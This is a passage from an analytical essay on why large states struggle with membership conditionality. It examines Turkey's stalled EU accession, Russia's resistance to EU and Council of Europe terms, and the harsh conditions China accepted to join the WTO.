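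Events after 2004 fit her explanation fairly well. In 2007 the army posted a statement on its website warning against the AKP's candidate for president, and in 2008 the Constitutional Court came within one vote of banning the party. The government therefore had good reason to weaken the generals and make parties harder to ban, whatever the EU offered. The government also launched a state television channel in Kurdish in 2009, when it was competing for Kurdish votes. But in 2006, after the PKK had resumed fighting, parliament widened the anti-terrorism law again.

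Her finding weakens the credibility view less than it first appears to. A government needs no outside reward for reforms it already wants, so their survival is little evidence of whether an offer of membership could have secured the others. The AKP kept up the reforms that restrained its rivals. By about 2010 the generals were no longer much of a threat to it, and most of the reforms the Union still required, such as independent courts and a free press, would have restrained the AKP itself. Those reforms needed a credible offer of membership, which Turkey no longer had.

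The government was also selective in reversing the reforms. It increased its control over judicial appointments in 2014. After a failed coup in July 2016, it dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree, and a referendum in 2017 replaced the parliamentary system with a powerful presidency. But civilians still control the army, which suits the government, and parliament has not restored the death penalty, although Erdoğan has often said he would sign a law restoring it.

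It is uncertain whether a credible promise would have made the AKP accept limits on its own power. Schimmelfennig's earlier work, described above, suggests that governments refuse even credible offers when complying would endanger their hold on office. A credible promise might have prolonged the reforms of the early 2000s without preventing what came after 2013.

### What Turkey would do to EU voting

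The credibility explanation does not rule out size, because size may be what made the promise of membership so hard to keep. The effect on votes is the easiest part of this argument to check, since voting weight in the Council depends partly on population. Turkey has about 86 million people and the Union about 450 million, so Turkey would have 16 per cent of the enlarged Union's population. It would be the largest member, just ahead of Germany. Around 2005, when Britain was still a member and Turkey had about 70 million people, the share would have been nearer 13 per cent.

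Most EU laws need a qualified majority in the Council, meaning at least 55 per cent of the governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. A group can block a law if it has more than 35 per cent of the population and at least four governments. Member governments signed a constitutional treaty containing this rule in October 2004. The treaty later failed, but they could have made these calculations while they were deciding on Turkey.

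If Turkey were a member, a blocking group would need just under 188 million people, and Turkey would supply 46 per cent of them. Germany now supplies about 53 per cent of the required population, so Turkey would have a little less blocking power than Germany does. The table uses rounded current populations.

| Group of governments | Share of population today | Share with Turkey as a member | Could it block a law with Turkey inside? |
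| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, France, Netherlands, Austria | 40% | 34% | No, though it can today |
| Germany, France, Italy, Austria | 49% | 41% | Yes, as it can today |
| Turkey, Italy, Poland, Hungary | – | 36% | Yes |
| Turkey, Poland, Romania, Hungary | – | 28% | No |

Existing members would lose some influence, but not much. The four countries in the first row, which pay more into the budget than they get back, could restore their veto by recruiting Sweden. Turkey would need at least three partners to block anything, and a few of the poorer eastern members would not be enough. Where the Union decides by unanimity, as on foreign policy and tax, each member has a veto regardless of population, so Turkey would have the same power to block a decision as Malta or Germany.

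The European Parliament would need a more awkward adjustment. The treaties cap it at 751 members and any one country at 96 seats. It now has 720 members, so if Turkey received the maximum, the existing member states would have to give up about 65 seats between them or change the treaties.

These numbers give governments reason to hesitate, though not to fear that Turkey would dominate the Union. The costs strengthen the case for hesitating. As both the largest member and one of the poorest, Turkey would be entitled to a great deal of regional and farm money under the existing rules, and would have a vote on changing them.

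### Size against Cyprus, religion and domestic politics

Most of the formal deadlock is over Cyprus, and that dispute had little to do with Turkey's population. Turkish troops have occupied the north of the island since 1974. In April 2004 Greek Cypriots voted down a United Nations plan for reunification, which Turkish Cypriots had accepted with Ankara's support. Cyprus joined the Union a week later, still divided, and gained a veto over Turkey's talks. Turkey felt it had done what the Union asked and then been penalised. It also broke a clear obligation by refusing to open its ports to Cypriot ships. Greece's treatment of Macedonia suggests that a much smaller Turkey would have faced the same veto.

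Other members may also have found the Cyprus dispute convenient. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier write that the members most sceptical of Turkey got the talks tied to the customs union dispute. They trace the opposition among voters and centre-right parties to national and cultural identity. But religion alone does not keep a country out. Albania, which has a Muslim plurality and fewer than three million people, was among the leading candidates when European Newsroom, a service run by European news agencies, reported on the Commission's 2025 review. Voters may object more to a Muslim country if it is large, which would make the effects of size and identity hard to separate.

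Ukraine is large too, and mostly Orthodox. It had roughly 40 million people before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, about half as many as Turkey. It is also poorer than Turkey and has a huge farm sector. It applied within days of the invasion and became a candidate four months later. In 2025 it hoped to finish membership talks in 2028, according to European Newsroom. The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026) lists it among four countries for which the Commission has proposed a roadmap to accession.

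Size and poverty evidently do not stop the Union from making a serious offer when its members see a strong enough strategic reason. It is still unclear whether they will honor the offer, because Ukraine has not joined and the hardest arguments over farm subsidies and the budget usually come late.

Domestic politics is the strongest rival to all of these as an explanation of the reversal. It explains which reforms the AKP kept and which it abandoned, and no veto in Brussels forced the party to jail opponents. It does less to explain why the Union hardened its terms in 2004 and 2005, just after Turkey's best years of reform.

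Turkey's size probably weakened the promise of membership without being the main reason it failed. Size led to the worries about labour migration and the budget, which in turn led to some of the special terms. A Turkey of eight million people would probably have received better terms on both, but it would still have faced the Cypriot veto and much of the opposition based on identity.

### How the migration deal gave Turkey leverage

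In 2015 more than 850,000 people, many of them Syrian refugees, crossed by sea from Turkey to Greece. EU governments badly wanted to stop the crossings, and Turkey, which was sheltering more than 2.5 million Syrians, was the state best placed to do so. Unusually for talks with an applicant, the EU needed an agreement at least as much as Turkey did.

Under the deal of 18 March 2016, Turkey agreed to take back people who crossed to the Greek islands without permission. The Union would resettle one Syrian from Turkey for each Syrian Turkey took back, up to 72,000. The Union promised €3 billion for refugees in Turkey and up to €3 billion more later. It also promised to open another negotiating chapter, work on the customs union, and lift visa requirements for Turkish citizens by the end of June if Turkey met 72 conditions.

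Arrivals in Greece fell from about 57,000 in February to under 4,000 in April, partly because countries further north had closed the route through the Balkans. The arrangement depended on Turkey policing its coast, which Turkey could stop doing whenever it liked and the Union could not quickly replace. Erdoğan threatened to open the border in November 2016, after the European Parliament called for a freeze in accession talks. In early 2020 his government stopped holding people back, and thousands gathered at the Greek land border. Greece kept them out with the Union's backing, which showed that Turkey's leverage had limits, but the Union still promised another €3 billion the following year.

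Turkey got money and high-level meetings but not visa-free travel. The Union insisted that Turkey narrow its anti-terrorism law, and Ankara refused, even more firmly after the coup attempt. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier cite visa-free travel as a reward that worked well in the Western Balkans because it was tangible, credible and close. The same reward failed in Turkey, where the government cared more about its security powers and had another way to pressure the Union.

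The deal also gave the Union more to lose by pressing Turkey on democracy. During the negotiations in autumn 2015, the Commission held back its critical annual report until after Turkey's election on 1 November. Turkey's leverage came more from its location than from its size. Belarus, with about nine million people, also tried to use migration as leverage at the Polish and Lithuanian borders in 2021, but gained much less.

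### Turkey and the Union in November 2026

Turkey is still formally a candidate. The Commission's annual report of 4 November 2026 found that the gap between Turkey's stated aim of joining and its democratic backsliding had "widened further", according to Reuters' *Turkey says EU comments on its rights record, judiciary are 'prejudiced, unfair'* (2026). The Commission criticised legal action against elected officials, opposition figures and civil society, and said Turkey had not addressed the problems that stalled the talks in 2018. *EU commissioner says recent Turkish actions widen gap with its EU membership goal* (Gumrukcu, 2026) reported a similar warning from the enlargement commissioner a month earlier, about media freedom and a crackdown on LGBTQ+ people.

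The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected the findings on courts and rights the same day. Its statement, *Regarding the European Commission's 2026 Report on Türkiye* (2026), accused EU officials of double standards but welcomed the Commission's comments on Turkey's economy and its role in defence. The ministry asked for decisions that would strengthen the prospect of membership and for a modernised customs union, but offered no political reform in return. The Turkish public is also lukewarm about joining. In surveys between February and April 2026, 46 per cent of respondents in Turkey supported membership, compared with 65 per cent in Ukraine, according to EU Reporter, a Brussels news site.

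The EU can still offer Turkey something it wants soon, which is a modernised customs union. When the EU signs a trade agreement with another country, that country's goods can enter Turkey without the corresponding duties, but the country does not have to lower its own duties on Turkish goods. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU ties Customs Union talks to Türkiye’s Cyprus stance* explains this imbalance and relays Greek Cypriot reports that the EU's envoy on Cyprus, Raffaele Fitto, would tell Ankara that talks on modernisation could resume if Turkey helped to restart negotiations on the island. If the reports are right, the EU is offering a modest, near-term reward for a specific step, without requiring democratic reform.

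Turkey has alternatives in foreign policy, but fewer in trade. CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes how Erdoğan uses the possibility of moving closer to Russia and China to gain leverage over Western governments. But *Keeping Turkey in the Fold* (Mankoff and Sağlam, 2025) concludes that Turkey's economy remains tied to Europe. *Turkey’s Four Headaches Are Also Europe’s* (Pierini, 2026) notes that a French-German "Made in Europe" trade proposal would exclude Turkey, even as both sides push for closer security ties. Pierini thinks Turkey's slide towards autocracy is the most likely reason for the uncertainty in both trade and security.

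Turkey comes closest to being a peer in defence. It has the largest armed forces in NATO after the United States, and an arms industry that European governments increasingly want to buy from. In April 2026 it signed a strategic partnership with Britain that covers defence industry cooperation, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) also describes an agreement between Airbus and Turkish Aerospace to supply Spain's combat training system. Britain has left the Union, but Spain is still a member and did not need the other members' consent to buy the system. The Union can withhold membership and a better customs union from Turkey, but it has much less control over defence cooperation, which its members can offer individually without asking for any reform.

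## The case that a great power refuses to be an applicant: Russia after 1991

Turkey wanted to join the Union but came to doubt that it could. A great power might not want to apply at all, because an applicant lets other states write the rules, inspect its progress and decide when it has done enough. On this view, governments care about status, the rank that other states grant them, as well as trade and money. A state that sees itself as a great power may refuse terms that an equally poor country with a humbler past would accept.

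The political scientists Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko make this argument about both Russia and China. They borrow from psychology the idea that a lower-ranked group can imitate a higher one in order to join it, compete with it, or seek distinction in another field. Membership conditionality requires imitation, which is much less attractive to a state that expects to stay in a junior position afterwards.

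In the compliance formula, status can raise the cost, *C*, because taking instruction is humiliating. It can also raise the benefit, *B*, if membership itself brings rank. Unlike the rest of *C*, the part due to status depends on who sets the rule and whether it binds them too, rather than on what the reform does. A great power should therefore resist a rule handed down to it but accept a similar rule from a body in which it has an equal seat. The Russian record offers a test of this prediction.

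In Levitsky and Way's account, Russia's size protected it from outside pressure. According to the status argument, Russia's leaders would have resented that pressure even without such protection, however poor the country was, because Russia was a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council.

### What leaders said about membership

At first, Russian leaders spoke of joining Western institutions as a natural goal. In December 1991 Boris Yeltsin wrote to NATO that Russia was raising the question of membership as a long-term aim, although officials soon said that the word "not" had been left out by mistake. His foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, wanted Russia to join the leading democracies as an equal. Russian leaders were vaguer about the European Union. In 1997 the prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, said that Russia hoped to join eventually, but the government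 never applied.

European leaders were friendly but offered alternatives to membership. At the end of 1989 the French president, François Mitterrand, proposed a "European confederation" that would include the Soviet Union. The proposal failed in 1991, partly because the Central Europeans feared that it would become a substitute for membership. At the Copenhagen summit in 1993, European leaders offered Russia only regular meetings and a partnership agreement. The next year Germany's defence minister, Volker Rühe, said openly that neither the Union nor NATO could integrate Russia.

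The Carnegie Endowment's *EU-Russia Relations* (2021) concludes that Russian membership was never a real prospect. It adds that even Russia's Westernizers, who wanted the country to modernise along European lines, never intended it to submit formally to European rules. It is hard to tell whether this unwillingness or the lack of a membership prospect came first. Russian politicians had little reason to argue at home for accepting EU law when nobody was offering membership in return.

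Bordachev (2019) writes in *Russia and Europe* that the European Union thought Russia too vast and too foreign for an association of small and medium-sized states to absorb. He adds that Moscow's own priorities were the G7 group of rich democracies and the World Trade Organization (WTO), where the United States had the decisive voice.

### The partnership agreement and the first Chechen war

Yeltsin and the EU's leaders signed the Partnership and Cooperation Agreement in June 1994. It lowered barriers to most Russian exports, with exceptions such as steel, and set up two summits a year. It committed the two sides only to considering in 1998 whether to start free trade negotiations. Poland and Hungary had got much more from the association agreements they signed in 1991, which provided for free trade in industrial goods within ten years and recorded their aim of joining the EU.

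In return, Russia agreed that respect for democratic principles and human rights was an "essential element" of the agreement, so a serious breach could justify suspending it. Under Article 55, Russia would also "endeavour" to bring its laws on matters such as banking, company law and competition gradually into line with the Community's, while the Community did not promise to adjust its own. The article required only an effort and set no timetable, and no further benefit depended on the result. Russia was therefore in the junior position of an applicant but lacked an applicant's incentive to comply.

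In December 1994 Russian troops entered Chechnya, a republic that had declared independence. In response, the Union held up both ratification of the agreement and an interim deal that would have brought the agreement's trade provisions into force early. In the spring of 1995 EU foreign ministers asked for progress towards a ceasefire, access for humanitarian aid, and a mission from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Russia let the mission into Grozny that April. After truce talks began in the summer, the Union signed the interim deal.

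Heavy fighting resumed within months, but the interim deal still took effect in February 1996, half a year before the war ended. The full agreement followed in December 1997. The Union's delay may have helped get OSCE observers into Chechnya, where they later assisted peace talks. But the delay did not get Russia to stop the war, which its leaders regarded as a fight for the country's territorial integrity.

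The Union's response to the second Chechen war followed a similar pattern. *Rosja wobec Unii Europejskiej*, a study from Warsaw's Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW), records that the Union suspended part of its aid to Russia in December 1999. It lifted this sanction in May 2000, when the fighting had eased and Russia had promised to admit European humanitarian organisations.

Aid gave the EU little influence over Russian politics even in quieter years. By 2003 the Russian economy ministry had taken over coordination of TACIS, the EU's assistance programme for former Soviet states. According to a joint Finnish-Russian report (FIIA and Carnegie Moscow Center, 2003), the programme planned €94 million in grants that year, of which 16 per cent would go to civil society, education and training. The rest would support reforms the Russian government had chosen.

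### Two strategies for one partnership

The European Council's *Common Strategy of the European Union of 4 June 1999 on Russia* (1999) welcomed Russia's return to "its rightful place in the European family" and set out what Russia should become. Russia replied that October with its own strategy for 2000–2010, which Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, presented at a summit in Helsinki. The two documents overlap on trade and security but describe very different relationships.

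| | The EU's strategy | Russia's strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main aim | A stable, pluralist democracy and a working market economy in Russia | Protecting Russia's interests and raising its authority in Europe and the world |
| Final relationship | Russia as part of a common economic and social space, with no offer of membership | A "strategic partnership" outside the EU's institutions |
| Law | Russian laws and standards move gradually towards the EU's | Some laws move closer, but Russia keeps its own legal system, standards and certification |
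| Trade | A possible free-trade area, after Russia joins the WTO | A free-trade area that does not hinder integration among former Soviet states |
| Help | Training and advice, including for courts, civil society and the media | More aid, partial debt relief, and compensation for the EU's eastward enlargement |
| Security | Regular dialogue and perhaps a Russian role in European missions | A European system in which NATO has no monopoly |

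Russia stated in its document that a world power must remain free to decide its own domestic and foreign policy. FIIA and the Carnegie Moscow Center report that European experts read the document as a "demanding and angry answer" to a text that Moscow had found "condescending and arrogant".

The timing supports the status argument. Russia had defaulted on its domestic debt only fourteen months earlier and was seeking relief on its foreign debt, yet its government asked for more money while refusing the supervision that normally came with it. If economic weakness were enough to make a state accept a subordinate role, Russia should have accepted one then.

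But a weak country does not necessarily depend on what a particular club offers. Russia already sold oil and gas to Europe, which would have kept buying them with or without the partnership. Bordachev argues that although the West was Russia's only source of investment and technology in the 1990s, the EU mattered very little to Russia's survival as a state. The EU also offered Russia much less than it offered Estonia or Poland. In the formula, *B* was barely above *A*, so even a government with no interest in status might have refused.

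Russian business also had material reasons to resist. FIIA and Carnegie Moscow Center describe an economy in which officials and company owners were closely entangled. The owners wanted Western technology, investment and customers, but not stronger European competitors at home. The report predicted that Russia would sign further agreements on adopting EU law and then not carry them out, as it had done with the 1994 agreement. Talk of sovereignty helped companies that feared competition, though officials may still have been sincere about it.

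In December 2002 the Commission's president, Romano Prodi, suggested that the EU could share "everything but institutions" with its neighbours. To join a common economic space on these terms, Russia would have had to adopt much of the acquis and follow later changes to it without a vote. Norway accepts a similar arrangement, but FIIA and Carnegie Moscow Center thought it would be unstable for Russia, because it contradicted the government's idea of the country as an independent power and would leave Russians living under laws that none of their representatives had helped to make. Some of this objection is about prestige, but a country of 145 million people also has a practical interest in influencing the rules that govern its economy.

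### Why Russia stayed out of the Neighbourhood Policy

In March 2003 the Commission proposed what became the European Neighbourhood Policy, a single framework for countries around the Union that were not in line for membership. Each neighbour would agree a plan of reforms with the Union and get closer ties, including better market access, as it carried them out. The first design included Russia. Casier (2019), in *The Unintended Consequences of a European Neighbourhood Policy without Russia*, writes that talks had made substantial progress when Russia decided at the last moment not to take part.

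Russia objected both to the policy's terms and to being grouped with countries such as Moldova and Tunisia. Carnegie Endowment (2014) describes a scheme that covered everyone "from Morocco to Moscow", whereas Russia wanted the Union to treat it as an equal. In March 2004 a deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Chizhov, accused the Union of trying to surround itself with a belt of subordinate states. He said others might see the policy as a mission to civilise a backward periphery.

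Russia instead got a separate arrangement with the Union to build four "common spaces", covering the economy, justice, external security, and research and education. The arrangement overlapped heavily with the Neighbourhood Policy, but formally the two sides were equals. According to OSW, however, the Union understood "harmonisation" of law to mean that Russia would adapt to European rules, while Russian officials suggested that both sides should adapt. The detailed plans, adopted in 2005, were so general that some Russian experts thought they concealed a deadlock.

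Russia lost very little by refusing to join the Neighbourhood Policy. It kept its summits with the EU, its energy sales and its access to EU funds, including the fund that later paid for the policy. The refusal shows that Russian leaders cared how the EU classified their country, but it is poor evidence of how much they would have given up for status.

Bildt, Sweden's foreign minister from 2006 to 2014, thinks Russia's insistence on being "an equal" implied a growing but hidden disagreement with the values behind EU enlargement. His view fits events in Russia, where Putin's government was bringing television, the regions and big business under its control. Independent courts and a free press would have limited its power, as they would have limited the AKP's in Turkey. Such a government would refuse the conditions even if it cared nothing about Russia's rank.

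The Union's members also weakened its demands. Högenauer and Friedel (2008), in *The EU and Russia*, describe how Germany, France and Italy each claimed a special relationship with Moscow, and how Russia used these claims to play them off against one another and against the EU's institutions. Silvio Berlusconi, the Italian prime minister, defended Russia's conduct in Chechnya at a summit in November 2003, when he was chairing the Union's meetings. Russian leaders could reasonably conclude that ignoring the Union's criticism would have few consequences.

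### What a membership offer might have changed

The EU never offered Russia membership, so Russia's case cannot show that such an offer would have failed. It shows what the EU could get from a great power with aid, summits and modest trade benefits. These may have secured access for observers and aid workers, and they got Russia to sign statements about democracy, but they did not change how Russia was governed. The EU also had little influence on eastern applicants such as Slovakia before it offered them membership, so its limited influence on Russia is not evidence that Russia would have refused to join.

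An offer might still have failed. The doubts about absorbing a huge, poor country that weakened the promise to Turkey would have applied to Russia too, which had about twice Turkey's population, so Russian leaders would have had good reason to expect a low *p*. The acquis would also have reached much further into their economy and courts than anything they had agreed to.

Russia did accept terms set by others where it expected an equal seat. It applied to join the world trading system in 1993 and spent nineteen years negotiating its entry. According to OSW, Russia agreed in 2004 to limit its tariffs, give European firms better access to sectors such as telecommunications and finance, and raise the gas prices its own industry paid on a set timetable, in return for the Union's support for its WTO bid. It also accepted limits on its missile-technology exports around the time it joined the space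 station project. These cases count against the claim that a great power will never be an applicant, but they fit the narrower prediction that it will accept rules from a body that treats it as a full member.

### Russia's early admission to the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe offers a closer test, because it gave Russia full membership and attached political conditions. Founded in 1949, it is separate from the EU and the European Council of EU leaders. It promotes democracy and human rights, and its members must accept the European Convention on Human Rights and the judgments of a court in Strasbourg. Russia applied in May 1992 and let outside lawyers examine its legal system. In 1994 they reported that the system fell short of the Council's standards.

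The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, froze Russia's application in February 1995 because of the war in Chechnya. It resumed work in September, after Russia and the Chechen leadership signed a military agreement. By January 1996 the agreement had broken down, and Russian forces fired rockets at a village where Chechen fighters were holding hostages. A week later, on 25 January, the Assembly voted 164 to 35 to admit Russia.

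The Assembly said in its opinion that Russia was "clearly willing and will be able in the near future" to meet the conditions. Nobody claimed that it already met them. Supporters of admission argued that rejecting Russia would isolate it and help its nationalists and Communists. The Communists had won the most seats in the December 1995 parliamentary election, and Yeltsin faced their leader in a presidential election in June 1996. Supporters also expected the Council to have more influence over a member than over an outsider, and they wanted Russians to be able to take their government to the Strasbourg court.

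Russia joined on 28 February 1996 with a long list of commitments. Its record on six of them was mixed.

| Commitment | Deadline | What Russia did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop executions | On entry | Executed at least 53 people in the first half of 1996, and carried out its last execution that August |
| Ratify the human rights convention | One year | Ratified in May 1998 |
| Ratify the protocol abolishing the death penalty | Three years | Signed in 1997 but never ratified |
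| Move prisons from the interior ministry to the justice ministry | As soon as possible | Moved them in 1998 |
| Take remand prisons away from the security service | One year | Transferred them formally in 2006, then reversed this by a law passed in 2025 |
| Withdraw its troops from Moldova | Three years | Never completed the withdrawal |

Russia mostly kept its promises to change legal procedure or move powers between ministries, but it broke the one that would have meant giving up a military position. Some of the promises it kept mattered a lot. Russia's Constitutional Court extended its ban on death sentences in 2009, partly because Russia had signed the protocol, and the ban was still in force when Russia left the Council.

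### Pressure on a member

The Council still had some leverage after admission. In June 1996 the Assembly warned that it might reject Russian delegates' credentials if executions continued, and the executions stopped within about two months. Yeltsin had already ordered a gradual reduction in the use of the death penalty, so the warning was probably not the only reason.

The Assembly had much less success when it asked Russia for larger concessions. It suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights in April 2000 over the second Chechen war, then restored them in January 2001 while the war continued. It suspended them again in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. This time Russia boycotted the Assembly, and in 2017 it stopped paying its contribution, about 7 per cent of the Council's budget. In 2019 the Assembly let the Russian delegation back with full rights, although Russia still held Crimea.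 As with Britain in 1974, a large member could use its payments as leverage against the organisation.

Membership also let Russia obstruct the court. By late 2006 it was the only member that had not ratified a reform to speed up the court's handling of cases, and it held out until 2010, delaying the change for every other member.

For individual Russians, however, the European Court of Human Rights was often the only independent tribunal available. Its first judgment against Russia, in 2002, concerned Anatoly Burdov, who had helped clean up after the Chernobyl accident and could not get the state to pay the benefits Russian courts had awarded him. He won compensation, but many others had the same problem. After a second judgment in his favour, Russia passed a law in 2010 that let people claim compensation in Russian courts when the state ignored a court order.

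Chechen families won more than 200 cases over killings and disappearances. Russia usually paid the damages but hardly ever prosecuted anyone. Its compliance worsened after 2015, when parliament gave the Constitutional Court the power to declare Strasbourg judgments unenforceable. In 2017 the Constitutional Court used that power to reject an award of nearly €1.9 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos, which the state had broken up.

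The Council of Europe suspended Russia on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and expelled it on 16 March, the day after Russia announced its withdrawal. It was the Council's first expulsion. Russia ceased to be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights that September, leaving more than 17,000 applications pending.

### Whether early admission wasted leverage

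Critics of the 1996 decision argue that the Council rewarded Russia before it had done much to earn admission. The vote showed that *q* in the formula was high, because Russia got in while breaking the standards it was promising to meet. The Council also acted a few months before an election, when Yeltsin probably most wanted the prestige of admission. The executions are the critics' strongest evidence. The president reviewed every death sentence for clemency, so Yeltsin could have stopped them without asking parliament. If the Council had required six months without an execution before entry, dozens of people might have lived.

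Waiting would have been less likely to win the Council of Europe the larger concessions. Russia's leaders valued membership, but they would hardly have given up Chechnya or their position in Moldova for it. Early admission also doesn't explain why Russia became more authoritarian after 2000 or invaded Ukraine. A longer wait might have produced better laws in the late 1990s, but a later government could still have ignored them.

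Waiting would also have delayed people's right to bring cases against Russia at the court in Strasbourg, a drawback the critics tend to leave out. Only members of the Council can ratify the human rights convention, and the court can generally hear complaints only about events after ratification. Russia ratified in May 1998, sixteen months before it sent ground troops back into Chechnya. If the Council had insisted on full compliance first, the families of people killed in the winter of 1999–2000 would probably have had no case. A short delay to secure the end of executions would have been worth it, but waiting for full compliance probably would not have been.

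## The case that a large power will pay for entry: China and the World Trade Organization

After fifteen years of negotiation, China accepted harsher terms to join the WTO than any earlier entrant had. The WTO makes the rules of international trade and settles disputes between its members. China's entry is the strongest precedent for the view that a large power will accept demanding conditions in exchange for membership.

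The deal also fits poorly with the status argument. Russia's record suggested that a great power resists rules that apply to it but not to the states that wrote them. China got a full seat and a vote in the WTO, but it also accepted obligations that existing members did not have.

### From application to a missed deadline

China applied to the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), on 10 July 1986, according to the WTO. China had been an original party to the treaty. The Nationalist government, by then in Taiwan, withdrew in 1950, but Beijing did not recognise the withdrawal and so asked to resume China's old place. One reason was that members could impose discriminatory terms on a new entrant, according to Feng's *The Politics of China's Accession to the World Trade Organization*, a book based partly on interviews with Chinese officials.

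The first talks were friendly. Members asked more than a thousand questions, mostly about central planning and prices, but Western governments liked China's reforms and had reason to be generous because of the Cold War. Both sides expected to finish within a few years. In June 1989, the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, and the developed countries broke off negotiations until late 1991. By the time talks resumed, the Soviet Union was collapsing and the United States was worried about its trade deficit with China.

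China badly wanted to reach a deal before the WTO replaced GATT on 1 January 1995, so that it could be a founding member. In November 1994 it announced that it would make no more concessions after 31 December. The United States held out for stricter terms, and the deadline passed without a deal, but China had resumed negotiations by May.

The episode made the threat of exclusion credible, because members had let China miss a date that mattered to it and China still returned to the talks. The delay also meant China had to commit to more in order to join, since the WTO covered services, farming and intellectual property much more fully than GATT had.

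China kept trying to join partly for prestige. Feng writes that its delegates, as observers at GATT, had to speak after every member and could not vote, while British-run Hong Kong was already a member. Chinese leaders also feared that Taiwan would join first. In the formula, a seat raised *B* by more than the unequal terms raised *C*.

### How Zhu Rongji used outside demands

Li Peng, who had made his career in the state energy sector, was China's premier for most of the 1990s. Fewsmith (1999) writes in *China and the WTO* that Li blocked entry by ensuring that China's offers fell well short of what Washington expected. Zhu Rongji, who replaced him in March 1998, wanted to reform the state-owned companies but at first showed little interest in the WTO. He thought that outside pressure on top of domestic reform would be too much to bear.

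Zhu changed his mind because of the state companies. Many were losing money, and state banks had to give them about 70 per cent of the banks' loans, with little prospect of repayment. The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 had just severely damaged the economies of countries with similar weaknesses. But managers, workers and ministries all had reasons to resist reform. Feng argues that Zhu came to see WTO entry as a way to overcome their resistance. Once China had an entry date, companies would have to prepare for foreign competition, and Zhu could attribute the changes to WTO rules. President Jiang Zemin shared this view, according to Foreign Affairs' *How the WTO Changed China* (2021).

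In April 1999 Zhu took a generous offer to Washington. President Bill Clinton's foreign-policy advisers wanted to accept it, but his domestic advisers warned that Congress would reject a deal without more protection for American textile makers and other industries. Clinton turned the offer down. His trade negotiators then published a 17-page list of what China had offered, and opponents in Beijing used it against Zhu. Critics on the internet called him a traitor. In May, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in what Washington said was an accident, and Jiang told an internal meeting that China had waited 13 years to join and could wait 13 more.

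Clinton soon regretted the refusal and spent months trying to restart the talks. The two governments signed an agreement on 15 November 1999 that Fewsmith judged about as strong as the April offer. China then had to finish its negotiations with the other members, including the European Union, and joined on 11 December 2001.

The WTO's demands seem to have strengthened one side of an argument within the Chinese government. Although a sceptic could say this was hardly leverage because China's leaders already wanted the reforms, Zhu had struggled to push them through without outside help, and a binding treaty made them harder for a later government to undo. The demands achieved much less while Li was premier, although the reward and the threat were similar. In a dissertation on the 1999 talks, Xu also finds that China tended to yield to American threats once reform-minded leaders had completed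 their rise to power and saw trade as a solution to economic problems.

### What China agreed to

Every applicant to the WTO has to open its market. China promised to cut its average tariff to about 9 per cent on industrial goods and 15 per cent on farm goods. These ceilings, which it cannot exceed without renegotiating, are low for a developing country. India's average ceiling is around 50 per cent. China also agreed to let foreign banks serve all Chinese customers within five years and to let foreign companies own up to 49 per cent of mobile phone operators within three years. In return, the United States only had to make permanent the ordinary tariff rates it was already renewing for China each year, without cutting its tariffs.

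The rules of conduct are normally the same for every member. *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System* (Qin, 2003) compares China's entry document with those of the 15 other countries that had joined since 1995. The others each had a standard main text of at most two pages, while China's ran to 11 pages, plus nine annexes and 143 paragraphs incorporated from another report. Qin traces this to a gap in the WTO's founding agreement, which lets a country join "on terms to be agreed" without limiting what those terms can be. Some members had already warned that extra obligations for newcomers would create two classes of membership.

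The WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001) contains three provisions that let other members treat China less favourably than they treated each other.

| Provision | What it allowed | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dumping cases | Importing countries could disregard Chinese prices and costs | 15 years |
| Special safeguard | Importing countries could restrict a Chinese product whose sales were rising fast enough to hurt their own producers | 12 years |
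| Review of compliance | WTO bodies examined China's record each year | Eight years, with a final review by year ten |

The rule on dumping was probably the most costly. A company is dumping if it sells a product abroad for less than it charges at home, and the importing country can impose a duty to cover the gap. Suppose a Chinese factory sells a bicycle for $100 both in China and in Europe. Normally that would not be dumping, but the rule let investigators replace the Chinese price with a price from another country. If that price was $150, they could find a gap of $50, and the importing country could charge a duty of up to 50 per cent. To avoid this, Chinese producers had to show clearly that market conditions prevailed in their industry.

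The special safeguard could target China alone and had a lower threshold than the ordinary safeguard, which requires "serious" injury to domestic producers. The United States used it only once, when Barack Obama put a 35 per cent tariff on Chinese tyres in 2009. The yearly reviews could end in recommendations but carried no penalties.

Other obligations reached further into how China was governed. It could enforce only trade rules it had published. It had to set up impartial tribunals to review officials' decisions, let all companies import and export most goods within three years, and abolish export taxes on all but a short list of goods. It could not require foreign investors to transfer technology as a condition of approval. None of these obligations affected the Communist Party's monopoly on power, although independent review of officials came closer to doing so than tariffs did.

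Part of the dumping provision expired in December 2016, and China expected other members to start using Chinese prices in dumping cases, but the European Union and the United States did not. China brought a case against the Union but suspended it in 2019, and it lapsed the next year without a published ruling. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that a club may keep a temporary penalty past its written end date.

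### Why a bigger market brought harder terms

Among WTO applicants, a more valuable market seems to bring tougher entry terms, although bargaining theory might suggest that China's huge market should have won it better ones. In *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?*, Pelc (2011) examined 18 recent entrants, using customs categories fine enough to separate thousands of products. After controlling for each country's other characteristics and how heavily it had protected each product before joining, he found that existing members made countries open up more when their markets were more valuable to those members.

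Pelc attributes this to the way countries join. In an ordinary trade round both sides cut tariffs, so a country with a big market can offer access to it in exchange for other countries' cuts. Existing members do not have to cut anything in return for an applicant's concessions. Their exporters decide where to push for cuts, and they push hardest where they can sell the most, so an exporter in Germany or the United States has little reason to lobby over Vanuatu's tariffs.

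Income also affected the terms of entry. Middle-income countries got the worst terms, because members demanded less of the poorest applicants and the richest had enough negotiating expertise to get a better deal. More democratic applicants resisted change in their key industries more than undemocratic ones did.

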